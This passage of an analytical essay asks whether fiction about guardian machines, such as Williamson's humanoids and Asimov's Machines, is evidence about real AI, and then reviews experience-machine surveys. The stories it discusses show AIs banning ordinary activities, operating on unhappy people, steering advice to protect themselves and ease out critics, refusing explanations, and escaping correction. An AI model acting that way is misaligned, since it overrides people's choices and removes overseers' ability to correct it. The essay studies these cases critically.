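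Someone else in the discussion compared a film title to a compressed computer file. Asking "You saw *Matrix*?" saves a long explanation, but it also brings to mind a lot that the speaker didn't intend. Writing out the argument takes longer but avoids this.

### "With Folded Hands" as an argument

Without Two Rivers, the androids and Wing IV, Williamson's argument looks roughly like this:

| Step | Claim | Does it need support from outside the story? |
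|---|---|---|
| 1 | People build a machine whose goal is to serve and obey them and guard them from harm. | No. This is the "if" of the argument. |
| 2 | The machine puts guarding first, and no benefit to a person outweighs any risk, however small. | Yes, about how real machines would weigh their goals. |
| 3 | Almost everything people value doing carries some risk. | Very little, since everyday life supplies it. |
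| 4 | The machine is able to stop people from doing those things. | Yes, about what machines will be capable of. |
| 5 | So it stops people from doing almost everything they value. | No. It follows from steps 1 to 4. |
| 6 | This makes people unhappy, and the machine counts unhappiness as harm. | Yes, especially about what the machine counts. |
| 7 | It can end the unhappiness by operating on their brains, and it doesn't count the operation as harm. | Yes, on both points. |
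| 8 | So it operates on people who remain unhappy. | No. It follows from steps 2, 5, 6 and 7. |
| 9 | Nobody can change the machine's goal or switch it off. | Yes, about whether lock-out would happen and last. |
| 10 | So people permanently lose most of what they value, and the machine changes those who mind. | No. This is the conclusion, from steps 5, 8 and 9. |

Step 2 is more extreme than it looks in the story, where most readers accept the ban on Aurora's cooking as typical of an overprotective machine. The humanoids can run several planets at once, so they could surely catch a knife before it cut her. A machine that only wanted to keep her reasonably safe would stand beside her and let her cook. It would have to forbid cooking only if it cared about the last tiny fraction of the risk and gave her enjoyment no weight against it. The prohibitions depend on this premise, which Williamson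 never states.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay worked out most of steps 1 to 5 without having read Williamson. The reader reasoned that if Asimov's robots may not let people come to harm through inaction, they would have to lock everyone in padded cells to keep them from ice cream and rock climbing. They would only have to do this for one generation, because they could never permit anything as dangerous as pregnancy. Somebody replied that this was the premise of "With Folded Hands". Another commenter came close to steps 6 to 8, pointing out that the prisoners' distress would also be a kind of harm, so the robots would fill them with "happy juice".

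These readers needed only Asimov's rule, as Norton would expect if the story contains an ordinary argument. They had no more evidence than Williamson did that a real machine would follow such a rule so strictly. The first reader later wondered whether the idea had really come from the film *I, Robot*. Yudkowsky had similarly warned that remembered fictions "rush in and do your thinking for you".

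Setting out the steps also shows how much the surgery weakens the argument. Premises 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9 need substantial outside support. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone thinks each is 70 percent likely if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five hold is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. An argument that leaves out the surgery, and concludes that people permanently lose most of what they value doing, needs only 2, 4 and 9 from that list. Its chance is 0.7^3, or about 34 percent. On these figures, including Sledge's operation, which is the part of the story readers are least likely to forget, halves the probability.

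The 17 percent is the chance of reaching that ending by Williamson's route, but other routes might lead to endings just as bad. Prime Intellect doesn't satisfy step 5, because it lets people do almost anything, yet Caroline still feels that nothing she does matters. Showing that no real machine would follow step 2 would refute Williamson's argument but not Williams's.

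## Do invented failures deserve more weight than invented successes?

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", published three years after "With Folded Hands", machines with a similar duty to prevent harm bring about a much happier result. It is the last story in his collection *I, Robot* (1950), and journalists still use it. In March, Deseret News (2026) opened an article about AI with its plot. Anyone who counts Williamson's story as evidence against guardian machines has to explain why Asimov's isn't equally strong evidence for them.

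### Asimov's Machines

In 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines plan the world economy, one for each region. They have ended war, famine and unemployment, but small things have started to go wrong. A steel company has produced too much steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and output from a mercury mine in Spain has fallen. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks the director of robot research to check the Machines for faults. The director says that no human could. Mathematicians used one artificial brain to help design a more complicated one, and after ten such steps nobody can follow the result. Byerley then asks a Machine to explain its mistake about steel, and it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation".

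Byerley discovers that people involved in the troubled projects belong to the Society for Humanity, whose members resent taking instructions from the Machines. He decides that they must be ignoring the Machines' advice on purpose, to destroy public faith in it. He plans to outlaw the Society and make applicants for responsible jobs swear that they are not members.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that the Machines are causing the trouble themselves. They know which executives tend to disobey, and they slant their advice so that disobeying it produces the result they want. Because they work for humanity and not for any one person, the First Law requires them to prevent harm to humanity. Economic disruption would do the most harm, and destroying the Machines would be the most likely cause. So they protect themselves by easing their opponents out of important jobs. One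 man loses his iodine plant to a more efficient competitor that his Machine never warned him about. He then becomes an engineer for the competitor, with less responsibility and lower pay.

Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that humanity never had any, since it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it didn't understand. Asimov gives the last word to Calvin, who suggests that the new arrangement may be wonderful.

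But Calvin admits that her explanation is a guess. Byerley has learned only that nobody can check the Machines, that one of them refuses to explain itself, and that people who oppose them lose their jobs. Machines that had started to serve themselves would look much the same to him, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Calvin's confidence comes from the First Law, which Asimov stipulated.

### Where the two stories differ

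Williamson's story came out before this one, so it can't be an answer to it. Stoddard points out that Asimov had already stated the Three Laws in "Runaround" in 1942, and that John W. Campbell, the editor who later accepted "With Folded Hands", had helped to formulate them. Williamson was therefore responding to Asimov's earlier household and factory robots. The two stories are still worth comparing because they start from similar duties and differ in only a few premises.

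| Premise | Williamson's humanoids | Asimov's Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule protects | Each person | Humanity as a whole |
| What they do about a small risk to one person | Remove it | Tolerate it, and even cause slight harm to protect a greater number |
| How they get their way | They take over homes, banks, police work and hospitals | They give economic advice and predict how people will respond |
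| What they do about unhappiness | Operate on the unhappy | Conceal the facts that would cause it |
| Whether people can correct them | No | No, if Calvin is right |

The first two rows explain most of the difference. Aurora Underhill could cook in Asimov's world, because a cut finger does humanity no harm. But a machine that protects humanity as a whole might sacrifice some people to benefit the rest, which the humanoids' rule doesn't obviously allow. Asimov removes this danger by having Calvin say that a Machine can harm a person only minimally.

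The stories are uncomfortably similar in the last two rows. Both sets of machines treat unhappiness as a harm and keep people ignorant for their own good, and nobody can correct either set. Calvin doesn't know whether the Machines will choose a world of farms, a world of cities, a rigid caste system or no government at all. She thinks any of these is possible, and she expects the Machines to act without asking, since people would resist. In Asimov's story, people's inability to correct the Machines is harmless only because the Machines' goal happens to be right.

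### The Culture

A more detailed success is the Culture, the spacefaring civilization in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. About thirty trillion people live there under the care of Minds, artificial intelligences that run its ships and enormous artificial worlds. Nobody is poor, nothing is compulsory, and there are no laws. People live for three and a half to four centuries unless they choose otherwise.

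Unlike Williamson, Banks explained his assumptions at length, in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). He began by warning readers that the Culture doesn't exist and is "only a story", then set out how such a society might come about. He supported some of his premises much better than others.

Banks's main political premise is that life in space makes tyranny difficult. A government can surround a rebellious town, but a ship that supplies its own needs can leave, and a government that destroys the ship loses whatever it might have contributed. The people on board depend on each other to stay alive, so they learn to share. Banks summed this up as socialism inside each ship and anarchy between them. He conceded that the argument is weakest at the beginning, when governments might still crush the first rebels.

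He had much less to say about why the Minds are kind, though the whole civilization depends on their kindness. He thought it only "quite possible" that AIs would agree to help the civilization that made them, and suggested that their designers could make this more likely. In the Culture, AIs build other AIs to want to live, to be curious and to enjoy thinking. A few turn out badly, and these can choose between redesign, a smaller role and a restricted exile.

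Banks also considered machines that copy themselves until they have used up the universe. He thought a real AI would find this mad and, worse, boring, because it would leave nothing to discover. That is true of his Minds, because he made them curious. Iceman gave CelestAI a different goal, and it fills galaxies with computers without any sign of boredom.

Banks took seriously the complaint that ruins Caroline's happiness in Williams's novel, written in the same year. He wrote that people hate to feel useless, and that the Culture's citizens would find it slightly empty only to enjoy themselves. His solution was Contact, an organization that helps less fortunate civilizations, so that people at home can feel useful through its work. Caroline would probably not have valued feeling useful through other people's work, but she could have left, because the Culture lets people go and live somewhere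 harder.

Critics disagree about how much of a success the Culture is. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes a liberal utopia with "dark places and puzzles" and perhaps the beginnings of a case against itself. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series* notes that machines are the protagonists of *Excession* and quotes another critic's remark that the Minds play out the main plot over the humans' heads. Banks gave the humans on a starship a status between "passengers, pets and parasites". They can vote on where the ship goes, and even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen.

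Banks admitted that the physics behind his starships was nonsense and that the comforts of the Culture were partly wish-fulfilment. He also remarked that his humanoids show no real greed, stupidity or bigotry. These are strong reasons not to treat the Culture as a forecast.

### One counterexample is enough

People who give the failures more weight can offer at least four arguments. One is that a single counterexample refutes a universal claim, just as one locked door disproves the claim that every door in a building is open. In the same way, one caring machine that ruined people's lives would refute the claim that a caring machine must be safe, while one that looked after people well would show only that success is possible.

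This advantage comes from the word "must", and a sceptic who uses the same word loses it. *Astounding* introduced "With Folded Hands" with the claim that to protect was to destroy. If this means that protection always destroys, one machine that protected people without destroying anything would refute it, and in the Culture stories such machines have existed for thousands of years.

What counts as a counterexample also depends on the claim. If the claim is that care and safety go together by definition, a coherent story is enough to refute it, though a real case already does: Williamson's mother cared about him and kept him in a crib for too long. If the claim is that no machine that engineers could build would care about people and still harm them, the counterexample has to be a machine that is possible in the real world. The humanoids depend on rhodomagnetism and Prime Intellect on the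 Correlation Effect, so neither is a counterexample as it stands. Somebody would have to replace the invented physics with something real and check that the plot still worked.

The same test applies to invented successes. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, called Asimov's laws of robotics "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. She found it slightly terrifying that a 100-page US Navy report had referred to them.

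Careful defenders of guardian machines don't claim that these machines must work. Goertzel thought his premises were likely and admitted that his proposed AI nanny might misread its own goals, so a story in which one fails only illustrates a possibility he had already acknowledged.

### Ten things that have to go right

The argument from logic is about what is possible. Another argument is about probability. A guardian machine turns out well only if many things go right. Its makers must choose a good goal and write it down correctly, the machine must understand it, nobody must steal control of it, and so on. Suppose there are ten such conditions, each with a 90 percent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is

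0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or about 35 percent. A single failure is enough to spoil the result, so a story of failure begins with the odds on its side.

The 35 percent figure depends heavily on the ten conditions being independent. If one careful team handles all ten, the conditions will tend to hold or fail together. If they always did, the chance of success would be 90 percent. People can also correct mistakes. Suppose they notice and repair four out of every five failures before any lasting damage. Each condition then effectively holds 98 percent of the time, and the chance that all ten hold is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent.

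Banks used the opposite argument. Governments that want to keep control of their people in space have to win every time, he wrote, but the rebels only have to win once. If each of ten rebellions had a 10 percent chance of success, and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or about 65 percent. Whether the arithmetic favours success or failure depends on which of them is final. A government that crushes nine rebellions still has to face the tenth. But if a machine with the wrong goal locks its makers out, they don't get another attempt. The argument from ten conditions therefore works best against a machine that nobody can correct. Williamson, Williams and Iceman all included such a machine in their plots, but they couldn't show how likely one is.

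Yudkowsky has argued that losing even one part of what people value could ruin everything. A future without boredom, for example, might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this view in an essay on AI and trust, and gives what he considers the closest thing to a formal argument for it. Two measures of a good life may agree about ordinary lives, but a powerful machine that maximizes one of them will search far beyond ordinary lives, where the two may be unrelated. Similarly, exam marks are a fair guide to what ordinary pupils know, but the surest way to get the highest possible mark is to steal the answers.

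Carlsmith doesn't think this is conclusive. Its supporters still have to explain when and why the two measures diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of "slightly different". Then he applies the argument to people. Some of his friends would be content with a perfect experience on repeat, or with a life in a simulation. If any small difference in values is fatal, these friends would ruin the future for Yudkowsky given enough power, and perhaps every person would ruin it for every other. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a machine that fills the universe with paperclips. If differences between people aren't always fatal, some differences between people and machines may not be either.

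Even if Yudkowsky is right, the reason to expect failure is his argument about values, which would be just as strong without Williamson's fiction. That argument also doesn't favor smothering over other kinds of failure. In the example with ten independent conditions, the chance that at least one fails is 65 percent, but the chance of the particular failure a story describes is only 10 percent.

### The cost of being wrong

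People who ignore a true warning about guardian machines may lose their freedom for good, whereas believing a false one may only waste some effort on precautions. By this argument, it is sensible to listen to Williamson even if he is probably wrong.

The usual way to weigh a precaution is to compare its cost with the loss it would prevent. It is worth taking when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the danger, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution. A £20 smoke alarm that would prevent a £100,000 loss is worth buying if the chance of needing it is more than 1 in 5,000. Most people who own one don't expect a fire, and buying it doesn't make a fire any more likely.

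The harm a mistake would do is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the mistake will happen. Someone who believes there is a 5 percent chance that a guardian machine would smother people may have excellent reasons to act on that risk, but they shouldn't raise their estimate to 50 percent because the loss would be terrible.

The precaution may also do harm. If Goertzel is right that the alternatives to his nanny might be worse, refusing to build one also risks an enormous loss. Byerley's response to the steel surplus is a smaller example. He is ready to restrict civil liberties across the world because of a theory that Calvin considers false. When a mistake in either direction would do great harm, the decision depends on p, and a story is very little help in estimating p.

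### Looking for ways to fail

The best of the four arguments is that invented failures give engineers specific flaws to check for, regardless of how probable those flaws are. Safety engineers examine a system by listing the ways it could break. They spend less effort listing the ways it could work, because the designers have already done that. Writers who invent failures do something similar for guardian machines, and they have found some good ones, each of which an engineer could check for in a real design. Williamson wrote a rule that covers harm but leaves out freedom. In Williams's novel, the machine takes away its maker's ability to edit it when he most needs to do so. Iceman's machine follows a rule about consent that doesn't mention drink.

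Hopeful stories also contain hazards, though their authors may not have meant them as warnings. "The Evitable Conflict" has at least three: machines too complicated for people to check, a duty to protect humanity that becomes a duty to protect the machines, and the quiet removal of critics. A designer who read only stories about failure would miss these hazards or have to find them elsewhere.

A success can also suggest safeguards. In Banks's Culture, people can change sex over about a year by wanting to. If life were better for one sex, more and more people would choose to belong to it, and everyone could see from the numbers that something was unfair. If most people spent their time drugged, that would be a sign that ordinary life needed improvement. With signs like these, people can find out that a society is failing without relying on what its rulers say. Two Rivers would have benefited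 from such a check, because the humanoids could make people content by surgery.

But a list of hazards doesn't show how likely each one is. A homeowner who lists "gas leak", "chip pan fire" and "meteorite" would need records of what has destroyed houses to know which deserves the most attention. No such records exist for guardian machines. A list drawn from stories is also likely to include too few dull hazards, because of the good-story bias Bostrom described.

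### Why a hopeful story might be stronger evidence

One can even argue that a success should count for more than a failure. The argument depends on how often authors write each kind of story. All the figures in the example below are invented.

Let the claim be that a guardian machine, if people built one, really would smother them. Suppose a reader begins with a belief of 30 percent in this claim. Suppose also that authors know a little about the subject, so that they write slightly more failures if the claim is true:

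| What the author writes | If smothering is the real outcome | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A failure | 82% | 78% |
| A success | 18% | 22% |

The reader picks one story at random. If it describes a failure, the likelihood ratio is 82/78, or about 1.05, which raises the odds from 0.429 (30 to 70) to 0.451 and the probability from 30 percent to about 31 percent. If it describes a success, the ratio is 18/22, or about 0.82, which lowers the odds to 0.351 and the probability to about 26 percent. The success changes the probability about four times as much as the failure does.

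Invented failures deserve less weight than invented successes because writers mostly write failures, whether or not caring machines would actually go wrong. Similarly, if a friend complains about four out of every five restaurants, his complaints tell you little about the food, but a restaurant he loves may be worth trying.

The two movements also have to balance. Before opening the book, the reader sees about a 79 percent chance of a failure, which would move her up by 1 point, and a 21 percent chance of a success, which would move her down by 4, so the expected changes cancel out. If they didn't, she could predict which way she would change her mind on average, and should have changed it already.

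Reading more stories adds no information if they contain the usual mixture of failures and successes. After eight failures and two successes, the reader's estimate is back at 30 percent. Ten failures in a row would raise it to about 41 percent, but only if the ten authors had made up their minds independently. Ten stories count for less if their authors were responding to each other. Stoddard describes science fiction as a kind of dialogue in which authors comment on each other's stories, and Williamson's comment on Asimov appeared in a magazine whose editor had helped write Asimov's laws of robotics.

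How the reader got the story also matters. If a sceptic gives her "With Folded Hands" to win an argument, he would have chosen a story about failure whether or not smothering was a real danger. The ratio is then 1, so she should stay at 30 percent.

The Culture is still not strong evidence for guardian machines. The example depends on authors' choices reflecting some knowledge, and Banks admitted that his were partly wish-fulfilment.

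### How common is each kind?

The figure of roughly 80 percent failures was invented, and it is harder to replace than it looks. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, surveyed 300 works, but some of these were non-fiction, and the purpose was to sort the hopes and fears into categories. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
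|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People becoming redundant to each other |
| Power over others | Machines turning against people |

A list that pairs each hope with a fear has equal numbers of both by design, so it can't show which are more common in the stories themselves. Other researchers have the impression that fears are more common. Beth Singler said in the University of Cambridge article that "the big problem with AI in fiction is dystopia". A Royal Society report on the limitations of the most widespread AI stories based its findings on discussions at four workshops in 2017 and 2018. Singler and the workshop participants may well be right, but their views don't come from a count of the stories.

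The more relevant figure is the proportion of failures among stories about machines that sincerely care about people. A count of all AI fiction would include every film in which robots rise up and shoot people, and those machines don't care about anyone. The failure rate among caring machines could be higher or lower than the rate across all AI fiction. Asimov wrote many stories about well-meaning robots, and a reader who began with him might think that success was normal.

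The pairs are more useful for understanding how writers arrive at their endings. Underhill gets a life free of work and becomes redundant. Síofra escapes death but has to ask whether she is still herself. In CelestAI's world everyone gets the company they want, and human beings no longer need each other. Each author makes a familiar hope come true, and then the fear that goes with it. This is a good way to build a plot, and a writer could use it without any opinion about what real machines would do.

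### The argument about the fleshlings

Even Yudkowsky, who named the error of generalizing from fictional evidence, has been accused of it. On 26 October 2025 he posted *On Fleshling Safety*, a 23,000-word dialogue, on LessWrong and asked readers to treat it as non-fiction inside a fictional frame.

Klurl and Trapaucius are intelligent machines. Trapaucius once released a simple self-copying chemical on an empty planet, and when he last looked, some 20,000 years ago, it had evolved into creatures of flesh that were making stone axes and bows. He is sure they can't become dangerous and will accept instructions from their maker. Klurl thinks Trapaucius is ruling out far too much. The planet is Earth, so every reader knows from the first page that the creatures will build nuclear weapons and won't be particularly obedient. Trapaucius is meant to resemble AI developers who are sure the systems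 they train will turn out as they want.

One commenter thought Yudkowsky's story was unfair. Klurl gives few reasons for his specific worries, but they keep matching what the machines find because Yudkowsky took them from real human history. In the commenter's parody, Twoicus worries that a random device will print 8,888,888,888, and Oneicus gives silly reasons why it won't. The device prints that number, and Twoicus claims to have won the argument. Refuting bad reasons for a belief doesn't make the opposite belief likely, but an author can make it seem likely by choosing the outcome.

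Another reader defended Yudkowsky, arguing that Klurl claims only that Trapaucius can't rule an outcome out, not that it will happen. The reader added that examples from human history may be the one kind that isn't fictional evidence, since human beings exist. The reader also argued that whether an invented story is fair as an argument depends on how often such things happen in the real world. A story in which a character prays and wins the lottery is an unfair argument for prayer, because most people who pray don't win. A story in which a character fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds is fair, because classes usually help.

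The critic still objected that Klurl acts on his fears as well as mentioning them, and that a reader who sees him repeatedly proved right will conclude that such things are predictable. The defender agreed that some readers might conclude this and that it would be unfortunate, but doubted that a simple change to the story would prevent it without losing something else.

I think each of them was right about a different claim. Evolution selects for successful reproduction, yet it produced creatures that use contraception. This refutes the claim that a selection process must produce creatures with the aims it selected for, and the refutation doesn't depend on anything Klurl says. But one example doesn't show how often this happens. A third commenter pointed out that if someone seeded many Earths, very few of them might produce a technological civilization. Readers can't tell from their own planet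 how rare that is, because they could only be reading on a planet where it had happened.

The ending complicates the lesson further. A device hidden under a mountain, which Trapaucius had built without knowing it, destroys all life on Earth before humanity can finish a superintelligence, so his civilization was safe from the fleshlings all along. One commenter noticed that an argument the dialogue treats as foolish was therefore sound, because there was a systematic reason why new forms of intelligence had never harmed the machines.

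The defender's test also applies to Williamson's and Asimov's stories. "With Folded Hands" is a fair warning if machines that protect people usually end up like the humanoids, and an unfair one if they seldom do. "The Evitable Conflict" is a fair reassurance if they seldom end up that way. A reader has to know how such machines usually turn out before she can judge whether either story is fair, so she can't learn it from the story.

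| Claim | What an invented failure can do | What an invented success can do |
|---|---|---|
| A caring machine must be safe | Refute it, if the story is coherent and the machine is possible | Give one example that fits, which proves nothing about "must" |
| A caring machine must do harm | Give one example that fits, which proves nothing about "must" | Refute it, on the same conditions |
| A caring machine would probably smother people | Raise the probability very slightly, if the author knew something | Lower it slightly, and by more if successes are rarer |
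| Designers have overlooked a hazard | Describe the hazard, without saying how likely it is | The same, as in "The Evitable Conflict" |
| A particular safeguard would work | Suggest how it might fail | Suggest the safeguard, without testing it |
| People should take precautions | Draw attention to a possible loss | Draw attention to what the precautions might cost |

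## Is a reader's horror evidence of anything?

Someone who accepts that Williamson made up the humanoids in "With Folded Hands" can still use readers' real horror at the ending as evidence. Most readers don't want the life the humanoids offer, even though it includes safety, leisure and freedom from money worries. Perhaps this shows that people value freedom, effort or contact with reality more than comfort.

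People do learn about their own tastes from things that don't exist. A couple looking at an architect's drawing of a windowless house may discover that they would hate to live there. But they can't learn from the drawing whether their builder is likely to leave out the windows.

If horror counts as evidence about values, longing must count too, because both are real reactions to an invented world. The same reader may long to live in Banks's Culture and be horrified by Two Rivers, because the Culture is at least as comfortable but lets people leave. If so, her horror at Two Rivers can't be a dislike of comfort.

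### Nozick's experience machine

Philosophers have a simpler test of the same values. In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out briefly between selections. While she is inside, she doesn't know that none of it is happening. Other people can plug in too, so she needn't stay outside to look after them. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

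Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into his experience machine, and he suggested three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine confines us to a reality no deeper than what people can construct.

Nozick then imagined two more machines to address the first one's shortcomings. A "transformation machine" would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a "result machine" would produce in the world any result you would have produced. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. That phrase describes Two Rivers better than the tank does, because the humanoids don't simulate anything. They cook real dinners that Aurora used to cook herself.

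Nozick's target was hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. A hedonist seems bound to say that you should plug into the experience machine. If most people refuse, they apparently care about something besides how life feels. But a majority can be wrong about what is good for them, so their refusal alone doesn't refute hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about reality because, perhaps, reality really is valuable. The argument then fails if something else explains the refusals better.

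### Asking people who are already plugged in

Most people do refuse. Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (about 84 percent) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when asked why, about a third of those who refused rejected part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had tried to rule that out. Some thought it would be depressing to come out every two years.

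Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that many people refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for what they already have. So he reversed the question. In the version quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), someone tells you that you have been connected to a machine all along, by mistake, because it was meant for somebody else. You can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life.

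De Brigard gave different groups of students different information about that real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported these results:

| What students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

The prison result is the least informative, since someone who values reality a great deal might still choose a pleasant illusion over a cell. The Monaco result is more surprising because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they have, even if it is virtual.

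Each group had only 24 students, so 54 percent is 13 people and 50 percent is 12. In a group that small, a result of 50 percent is compatible with a true figure from about 30 to 70 percent. De Brigard also didn't give any group Nozick's original question, as Weijers pointed out. The comparison with 84 percent is therefore between students in different places who answered different surveys.

Even so, the reversal is a better test than the original question. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of people who deeply value reality would refuse to plug in, and that 75 percent of people who are merely attached to their present lives would also refuse. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 90/75, or 1.2, in favour of valuing reality, so it hardly distinguishes the two motives. Suppose also that, on learning they were already in the machine, 80 percent of the first group would leave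 but only 20 percent of the second. A decision to leave then has a ratio of 80/20, or 4, which makes it stronger evidence of valuing reality.

De Brigard's scenario has a bias of its own, however. Richard Rowland noted in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) that it makes the machine the status quo, so people who dislike change will now favour the machine. The philosopher Basil Smith raised the further difficulty that students who unplug also lose everyone they know, which Weijers took seriously in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). A woman who stays connected for her husband's sake may care little about machines or the status quo.

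### Deciding for Boris

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions by asking about a stranger called Boris. Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, with no idea that anyone was switching him. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for good, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and assuming the machine always worked.

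This time 54.5 percent chose the machine, compared with 16 percent for Nozick's version. Weijers had also tested versions in between, so he could estimate how much each change contributed:

| Change to the scenario | Increase in people choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Reduce distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine works | 16 percentage points |
| Choose for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
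| Let the stranger have spent half his life in each place | 12 points |

The last change is the clearest measure of attachment to the present, because it leaves Boris with no single way of life to preserve. It accounts for less than a third of the total. Choosing for somebody else may also weaken the attachment, but people could have other reasons for being more willing to change a stranger's life than their own.

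Rowland noticed that Boris is also much happier in the machine. People might choose it for him because they think pleasure matters more than reality, without thinking that reality is worthless. If H is the happiness in each life and w is the value someone places on contact with reality, that person will choose the real life when

H(real) + w > H(machine)

If w is 10, a real life with 60 units of happiness is better than a machine life with 65 but worse than one with 80. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, so that any w above zero would make the real life better. He put the question to 81 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and 73 of them chose the real life for Boris.

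Rowland gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious mistake. He anticipated the complaint and checked people's written explanations, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. But when people give up nothing by choosing reality, even someone unsure whether reality matters has good reason to choose it. Rowland's result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it barely helps us estimate how much comfort they would give up for it.

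A newer experiment also finds that people differ. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Gonzalo Arrieta Zefferino asked participants to choose for another person who held false beliefs. Of these participants, 42 percent treated that person's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22 percent treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29 percent cared about both his beliefs and the truth. So about seven in ten gave some weight to the truth.

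### A pill, or a machine that all your friends have entered

People's answers also depend on how the pleasure is delivered. Hindriks and Douven (2018, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) compared a short version of Nozick's machine with a pill. They found that 29 percent of people accepted the machine, while 53 percent accepted the pill. A pill is more familiar than the machine, and it leaves people in the real world with their senses intact. It changes how they feel about that world, so they give up having feelings that suit their circumstances.

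The surgery in Williamson's story is more like this pill than the tank. When Underhill visits Sledge, the old man is in a real hospital, talking to a real friend, and is content despite having every reason not to be. If the 53 percent are typical, many people don't object to artificial contentment in itself. They might object to Sledge's because the surgery took away his memories and his life's purpose, or because he didn't ask for it, whereas Hindriks and Douven's participants could refuse the pill.

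Weijers's later study, which he presented as workshop slides, bears directly on CelestAI. In its first scenario, it is 2062 and you have tried an experience machine and enjoyed it enormously. You can have a permanent place in one, with no illness or disability, but everyone you meet there will be simulated. Of 140 Americans who answered online, 42 percent said it would be best for them to accept. In the second scenario, all your family and friends have already gone into machines of their own, and you will never have contact with them again whatever you do. Your machine can supply enhanced versions of them. Of the 101 people given this scenario, 68 percent said they should accept.

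The machine was the same in both versions. Once people had lost their reasons to stay outside, the majority went from refusing to accepting. Each upload leaves the remaining people with fewer reasons to stay outside, so CelestAI can get a yes from someone who values reality as much as they did at the start.

The answers also make it harder to use horror at Iceman's story as evidence. Its readers already disagree about whether it is a utopia. Some may picture leaving their families behind and others may picture everyone going together, so readers with the same values could react in opposite ways.

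### Would you leave Cyberspace?

Readers live in a world where people grow old and have to work, so their horror at Prime Intellect's Cyberspace is partly a preference for the world they know. De Brigard's reversal gives them a way to check. Suppose you have lived in Cyberspace for almost six centuries and have friends there whom you met four hundred years ago. Somebody offers you a mortal life with stone tools, in which some of your children will probably die. If you would refuse that as firmly as you now refuse Cyberspace, much of your horror may come from attachment to the life you already know.

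Most of the residents in Williams's novel don't want to go back, but the same bias could explain their contentment, so it doesn't settle the matter any more than readers' horror does. Caroline is more interesting, because she wants to give up the life she has lived for centuries. A real person who did that would be good evidence that something other than habit was at work, but Williams made her up, and only his readers' reactions are real.

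Asking CelestAI's ponies would be even less useful, because habit may explain some of their contentment and CelestAI's editing may explain the rest.

Both imagined worlds also differ from Nozick's tank in ways that might change people's answers. The residents know where they are, whereas Nozick's user is deceived. In Cyberspace they also have real company. In a later version of his argument, from 1989, Nozick considered a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, with each person's part matching the others'. He thought this might be less objectionable, but still objectionable. The surveys described here didn't test that version.

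They also provide little evidence about freedom or effort, which people in Two Rivers lose. Weijers came closest to testing this, by accident. In an earlier version of the Boris survey, he told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and about 60 percent chose the machine. When he later changed this to say that it only felt that way, 54.5 percent chose it. The difference is small and the two versions went to separate groups of students, so it is a hint at most.

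A horrified reader may not know which loss caused the horror. Williamson takes away Underhill's business, his carpentry, his privacy and his friend's mind, and readers react to all of it at once. They could learn more by changing one thing at a time, as Weijers did. For example, they could ask whether the ending would still be horrible if the humanoids never operated on anyone, or if they did everything else but let Underhill mend his own screen door.

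### How stories produce the reaction

A good writer also shapes how readers feel. If Williamson had put a cheerful visitor at Sledge's bedside instead of Underhill, readers might have felt relieved for the old man. Part of their horror therefore comes from how Williamson wrote the scene, and psychologists have studied how such writing changes what people believe.

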